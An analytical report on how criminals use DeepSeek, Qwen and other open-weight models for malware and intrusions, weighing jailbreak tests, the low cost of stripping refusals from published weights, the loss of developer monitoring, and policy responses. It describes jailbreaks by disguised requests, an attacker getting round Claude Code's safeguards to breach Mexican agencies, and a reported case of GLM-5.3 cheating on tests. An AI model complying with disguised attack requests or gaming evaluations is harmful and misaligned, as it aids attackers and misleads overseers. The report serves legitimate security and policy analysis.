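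Check Point made a small comparison of this kind in July 2026. Bukhteyev asked V4 directly for ransomware, and it refused in every mode. When he disguised the purpose, "Instant" mode consistently produced relevant code. "Expert" mode refused several times, produced one program that didn't work, and produced one that did. ChatGPT and Claude either refused similar requests or wrote harmless versions.

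Bukhteyev didn't say how many attempts he made with any of the models, or which versions of ChatGPT and Claude he used. The one working program from Expert mode could have come from five attempts or fifteen. If he tried ChatGPT and Claude only a few times each, their safeguards could have had the same failure rate without a failure appearing in his tests. He also acknowledged that a user could get similar results from other leading models by asking for innocent-looking pieces and assembling them, which takes more skill. The difference he found was therefore in how much a beginner could get from a single request. That fits Check Point's original worry about low-skilled attackers better than anything in the February post did.

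### The evidence on Qwen

There is much less evidence on Qwen, even though Check Point treated the two families alike. The best figures come from a test by DeepSeek, a competitor. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of jailbreak requests, about the same as GPT-4o and a little worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did better than GPT-4o on plain requests. If these results are right, this version of Qwen had ordinary safeguards for early 2025, and Check Point was wrong to group it with R1.

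Protect AI's *Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) also rated Alibaba's hosted model above DeepSeek-V3 on security. Protect AI sells the tool it used for the assessment. Capitella told Infosecurity Magazine in February 2025 that WithSecure was testing Qwen too, but that would again have been a test of prompt injection. None of the 2026 evaluations by CAISI, FAR.AI and Check Point reported results for Qwen. The smaller Qwen models, which are the easiest to run at home, may behave quite differently from the 72-billion-parameter version.

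### What the developers have said and done

DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that sharing models openly "introduces potential risks of misuse", and wrote that open models, including Qwen, face more severe jailbreak problems because local copies run without a filter. It advised developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like its own, and published the instructions that its filter model follows. This advice is useful to honest businesses, but criminals running R1 on their own computers have no reason to follow it.

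Alibaba's account of how it trained Qwen3, its 2025 generation of models, puts little emphasis on safety. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes two core objectives for the later stages of training: letting users control how much the model reasons, and making small models efficiently from large ones. Training on human preferences was meant to improve helpfulness, engagement and style. Alibaba has also released filter models called Qwen3Guard, but, as with DeepSeek's filter, whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

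Much less is known about how either company monitors its users. DeepSeek can monitor people who use its own service. Its privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, allows it to collect prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses and device identifiers. But none of the tests above measured whether DeepSeek or Alibaba closes the accounts of people who misuse their models. To find out, a tester would have to behave like a criminal for some time and see how the company responded. The closest comparison is the lone hacker described by Unit 42, who probably lost an OpenAI account but could still use DeepSeek.

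### Whether weaker safeguards attracted criminals

DeepSeek's models had weaker protection against jailbreaks than the best American ones, but criminals may have chosen them for other reasons. Bukhteyev lists free access and wide availability as attractions alongside lower refusal rates. The Gentlemen's administrator recommended the Chinese models for their effectiveness.

Something besides weak safeguards seems to have drawn criminals to R1 and Qwen in early 2025, and the publicity around the January releases is an obvious candidate. Shykevich said criminals were experimenting most with Qwen, which gave far fewer unsafe answers than R1 in DeepSeek's test. Llama 3.1 was about as easy to jailbreak as R1 and had come out months earlier, yet Check Point reported no rush to Llama. This evidence is not conclusive, because Shykevich was giving an impression and the criminals may have used versions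 of Qwen other than the one tested.

Price is a fairly weak explanation for criminals' use of these models. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. For a ransomware group that earns money from each paying victim, savings of this size probably matter less than whether the model will do what the group asks.

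Capability can explain why criminals use DeepSeek at all, but not why they would choose it over the best American models. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and estimated its score on a set of difficult hacking challenges at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Someone who picks V4 over GPT-5.5 gives up a good deal of ability, possibly in return for fewer refusals or easier access from Russia or China. For many users the two go together, because someone banned by OpenAI needs a provider that will still take them.

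TeamT5's account of Chinese hackers is still the strongest evidence that safeguards influence which model attackers choose, but CrowdStrike's four groups mostly used Claude, which suggests otherwise. Better safeguards evidently slow attackers down somewhat and push some of them towards DeepSeek, but many others put up with the inconvenience.

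## Whether publishing model weights adds to the danger

DeepSeek can improve the safeguards on its own service, but it can't recall or change the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. The argument against open-weight models, which applies equally to Qwen and Meta's Llama, is that users can train the refusals out of downloaded weights, and nobody can log or ban a person who runs the model on their own machine. Open release would therefore allow misuse that a hosted model would have prevented.

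### The argument step by step

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could do that with published weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to withdraw every copy or make sure that every copy gets safety updates.

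Models soon become obsolete, but they can still do everything they could do on the day of their release. Although few people would choose R1 today, it can still write a convincing phishing email if it could do so then.

Training a model to stop refusing requests is cheap. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) put the cost for GLM-5.3, which China's Z.ai released in August 2026, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives a figure of about $1,200. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the altered copy, such as the uncensored Qwen 3.5 that a member of The Gentlemen recommended.

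People jailbreak closed models too, but the developer can block a jailbreak and close the accounts that used it. Check Point Research found forum users complaining that new jailbreaks for Claude were costly to develop because the accounts eventually got shut down. An uncensored copy of an open-weight model keeps working, and some open-weight models hardly need altering. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks and the model refused none of them.

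The loss of monitoring is probably the most important danger that publishing weights adds. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a China-linked espionage campaign that had used Claude Code. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the campaign came to light only because the hackers used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic see what they were doing and cut them off. Monitoring misses a lot, partly because someone using a stolen account looks like a paying customer, but it catches some attackers and leaves records for investigators. With a self-hosted model, neither the developer nor a hosting company has any records to check.

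### What Qwen added to the infostealer

Even if every step is right, the criminals might have done the same harm with something else. Marginal risk is the harm that a model's release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues designed a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an assessor specifies the threat, works out the risk and defences that exist without open models, shows what risk the release adds, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to determine the marginal risk for cyberattacks.

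Publishing Qwen's weights probably added little to the danger from the infostealer that a single criminal reportedly made with Qwen in early 2025. Without Qwen, he could have bought a ready-made infostealer from other criminals, or tried ChatGPT or Llama. FunkSec had already produced working ransomware with AI help. Antivirus software also looks for the same suspicious behaviour however the code was written. Qwen may have saved him the purchase price, or given him a program that antivirus software did not yet recognise, but there is no public sample to check. If he used the hosted Qwen2.5-Max, open weights added nothing to the risk.

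Comparing each new release only with the models already available can understate the danger. R1 may have added little to what Llama offered, and each later model little to the one before, but together they have taken open-weight models from writing clumsy scripts to producing working attacks. A better comparison is with a world in which nobody publishes the weights of strong models. This hardly changes the answer for the infostealer, because ChatGPT and ready-made malware would still exist.

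The answer is different for GLM-5.3. Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights. But the House Homeland Security Committee notes that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

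The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because users later modify the model. It also found that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

### Self-hosting in practice

Open weights help criminals escape monitoring only if they run the model themselves, and few seem to manage it. In early 2026 Check Point Research found forum users of all skill levels looking into self-hosting to avoid moderation and bans and keep their work private. They quoted costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot" without that investment. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". He still found commercial models useful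 despite their growing restrictions.

Tests by RAPTOR's developers suggest the same. RAPTOR is a legitimate security research tool. Commercial models reliably wrote attack code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, but the developers marked locally run models as "often broken".

These findings may exaggerate the difficulty of self-hosting. Two of the models that the forum users had installed, WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, date from 2023, so some of the disappointment comes from using small, old models. The quoted costs seem to include training, which someone who downloads a ready-made uncensored copy can skip. A cost of $50,000 would also deter a beginner much more than a ransomware group with hundreds of victims. In February 2025 Check Point was most worried about low-skilled attackers, but self-hosting looks more useful to groups with money and technical staff.

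According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), more advanced attackers use commercial models for most tasks and turn to open or uncensored ones where commercial providers restrict the output. An open-weight model can therefore add to the danger even if attackers use it for only a small part of their work.

### How long the limit will last

Shykevich predicted in 2025 that open-weight models would become an efficient alternative for malware developers as they improved. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months for most of 2025.

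The lower figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than well-defended real ones.

The gap may not have narrowed since. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models, though it used a different measure from AISI's. A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks on software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study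 shows*.

A criminal only needs a model that can do the job, not the best one available. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Forum users complained mainly about poor output, but that complaint is becoming outdated.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold in memory. A group can rent bigger machines, but it needs someone who knows how to set them up, and Protagor of The Gentlemen admitted that he didn't.

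By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point against calls to ban open models. A month is a short time, and self-hosted use is hard to detect, so the lack of attributed attacks is evidence mainly against predictions of immediate disaster.

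### Chinese, weakly safeguarded and open-weight

Discussions of DeepSeek and Qwen often treat these three properties as one. Three well-documented cases from late 2025 and 2026 separate them.

| Case | AI tools | Chinese company? | Open weights? | Who could monitor the use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VoidLink | ByteDance's TRAE | Yes | No, a hosted commercial tool | ByteDance |
| EvilTokens | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | No | Llama only | Groq, OpenAI |
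| Mexican agencies | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | No | No | Anthropic, OpenAI |

VoidLink is a framework for attacking Linux and cloud systems, with more than 30 add-on modules. One developer produced over 88,000 lines of code for it in under a week with the paid version of TRAE, a programming tool from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The project plan had allowed 30 weeks for three teams, and Check Point Research at first thought a team had built it.

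Check Point credited the result to the developer's security knowledge and methodical use of the tool. Its digest doesn't say which model the developer used in TRAE, so the case is poor evidence about Chinese models. It is better evidence that hosting a model gives a company the chance to notice misuse but doesn't ensure that it will. The developer's own security mistakes exposed the AI's role.

The EvilTokens phishing service ran two versions of Llama on the servers of Groq, an American company that hosts other developers' models. The smaller one searched up to 5,000 stolen emails for account numbers and payment deadlines, and the larger one drafted fraudulent messages in the victim's style. Check Point Research thought the operators had deliberately kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI, which monitored its users more closely, and sent it only the innocent-looking translation work.

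If that is right, the host's weaker monitoring was what mattered. Open weights made this possible by letting companies other than Meta offer Llama. But Groq could still have filtered the requests or closed the account, which nobody can do with a self-hosted model.

The Mexican case involved Claude Code and GPT-4.1, which are neither Chinese nor open-weight. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine government agencies and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. Claude Code carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, and GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a way round its safeguards. The attack depended on very capable models and on safeguards that failed against someone persistent, so a ban on Chinese or open-weight models would have made no difference.

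None of the three attackers hosted a model. These cases show how much damage people can do without self-hosting, but they aren't evidence that self-hosting is harmless.

### Whether Chinese models make attackers harder to catch

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a different argument in *Dark models* (2026). Lee says attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models because the Chinese companies don't report criminal misuse, so attackers escape the authorities' attention.

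This is a good criticism of DeepSeek and Alibaba as hosts. It has less to do with open weights, since DeepSeek could report misuse of its hosted service and still publish its models. The developer's nationality also makes no difference once someone runs a model privately, because Meta knows no more about a person running Llama at home than Alibaba knows about one running Qwen.

Lee's first example doesn't quite support the argument. In July 2026 an AI system mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, couldn't determine which model had run it. The case shows how hard it is to identify the model, but it isn't evidence that using a Chinese one made the attackers harder to catch. Lee gives more weight to TeamT5's account of Chinese groups using DeepSeek,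 which is a Chinese model, although TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the attackers had used.

Punishing attackers also depends on much more than an AI company's records. Attackers who host their own model still need servers and internet addresses to attack from, and investigators can trace those. According to Lee, US authorities in August seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that a Chinese contractor group had operated since 2018.

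### The case for openness and what governments have proposed

AISI lists several benefits of open weights, although it also warns of "persistent and irreversible" risk from highly capable models. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their needs, and the provider can't suddenly change or withdraw it. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work. Kapoor and colleagues also cite competition and a wider distribution of power.

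Defenders also benefit from published weights. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, because well-staffed organisations will get more out of the same model than a hospital with old equipment.

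American policy at first favoured open model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting them at that time and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because they might become global standards. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report recognised that open-weight models benefit research and users with fewer resources, but warned that their safeguards are easier to remove and that the models cannot be recalled.

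China's government also wants both openness and control. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In a July 2026 speech to a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged attendees to encourage open source and called for monitoring and early-warning systems, the think tank CNAS (2026) reports. Draft export controls that followed in October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

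By late 2026, Washington had become much more worried about Chinese models. The House report recommended building American alternatives, tracking where companies use Chinese models, and sharing information about threats. AsiaOne reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of such models. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to the House report. Some people expected the government to blacklist other Chinese developers for allegedly copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, but Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that it had not done so by mid-October.

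Disclosure might reduce American businesses' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do very little about crime, because ransomware groups wouldn't make the disclosure. The House report's best evidence of harm is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is serious misuse, but DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the breaches don't show that the attacker needed published weights.

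### What can still work after release

Governments could require the companies that host open-weight models to monitor and report misuse. This would cover Groq in the EvilTokens case and Hugging Face in the LameHug case, whoever developed the model. Requiring DeepSeek and Alibaba to report as well would meet part of Lee's objection, though only Beijing could easily make them do so. Attackers could move to hosts in other countries or to their own machines, but self-hosting is still enough work that many would probably not bother.

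Developers can also filter hacking material out of the training data. They have to do this before release, but the effect carries over to every copy. Moonshot did it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor. Someone with the right data could also train some of the missing knowledge back in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that such measures can help substantially in combination, but acknowledges that nobody knows how effective they will be.

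A delay before publication gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is very little time to update a hospital's computers.

Stronger defences are the only remedy that works against every kind of model, including the closed ones used in Mexico. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have urged organisations to prepare. Lawfare took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from people who would misuse them.

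Faster updates should be a high priority. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.
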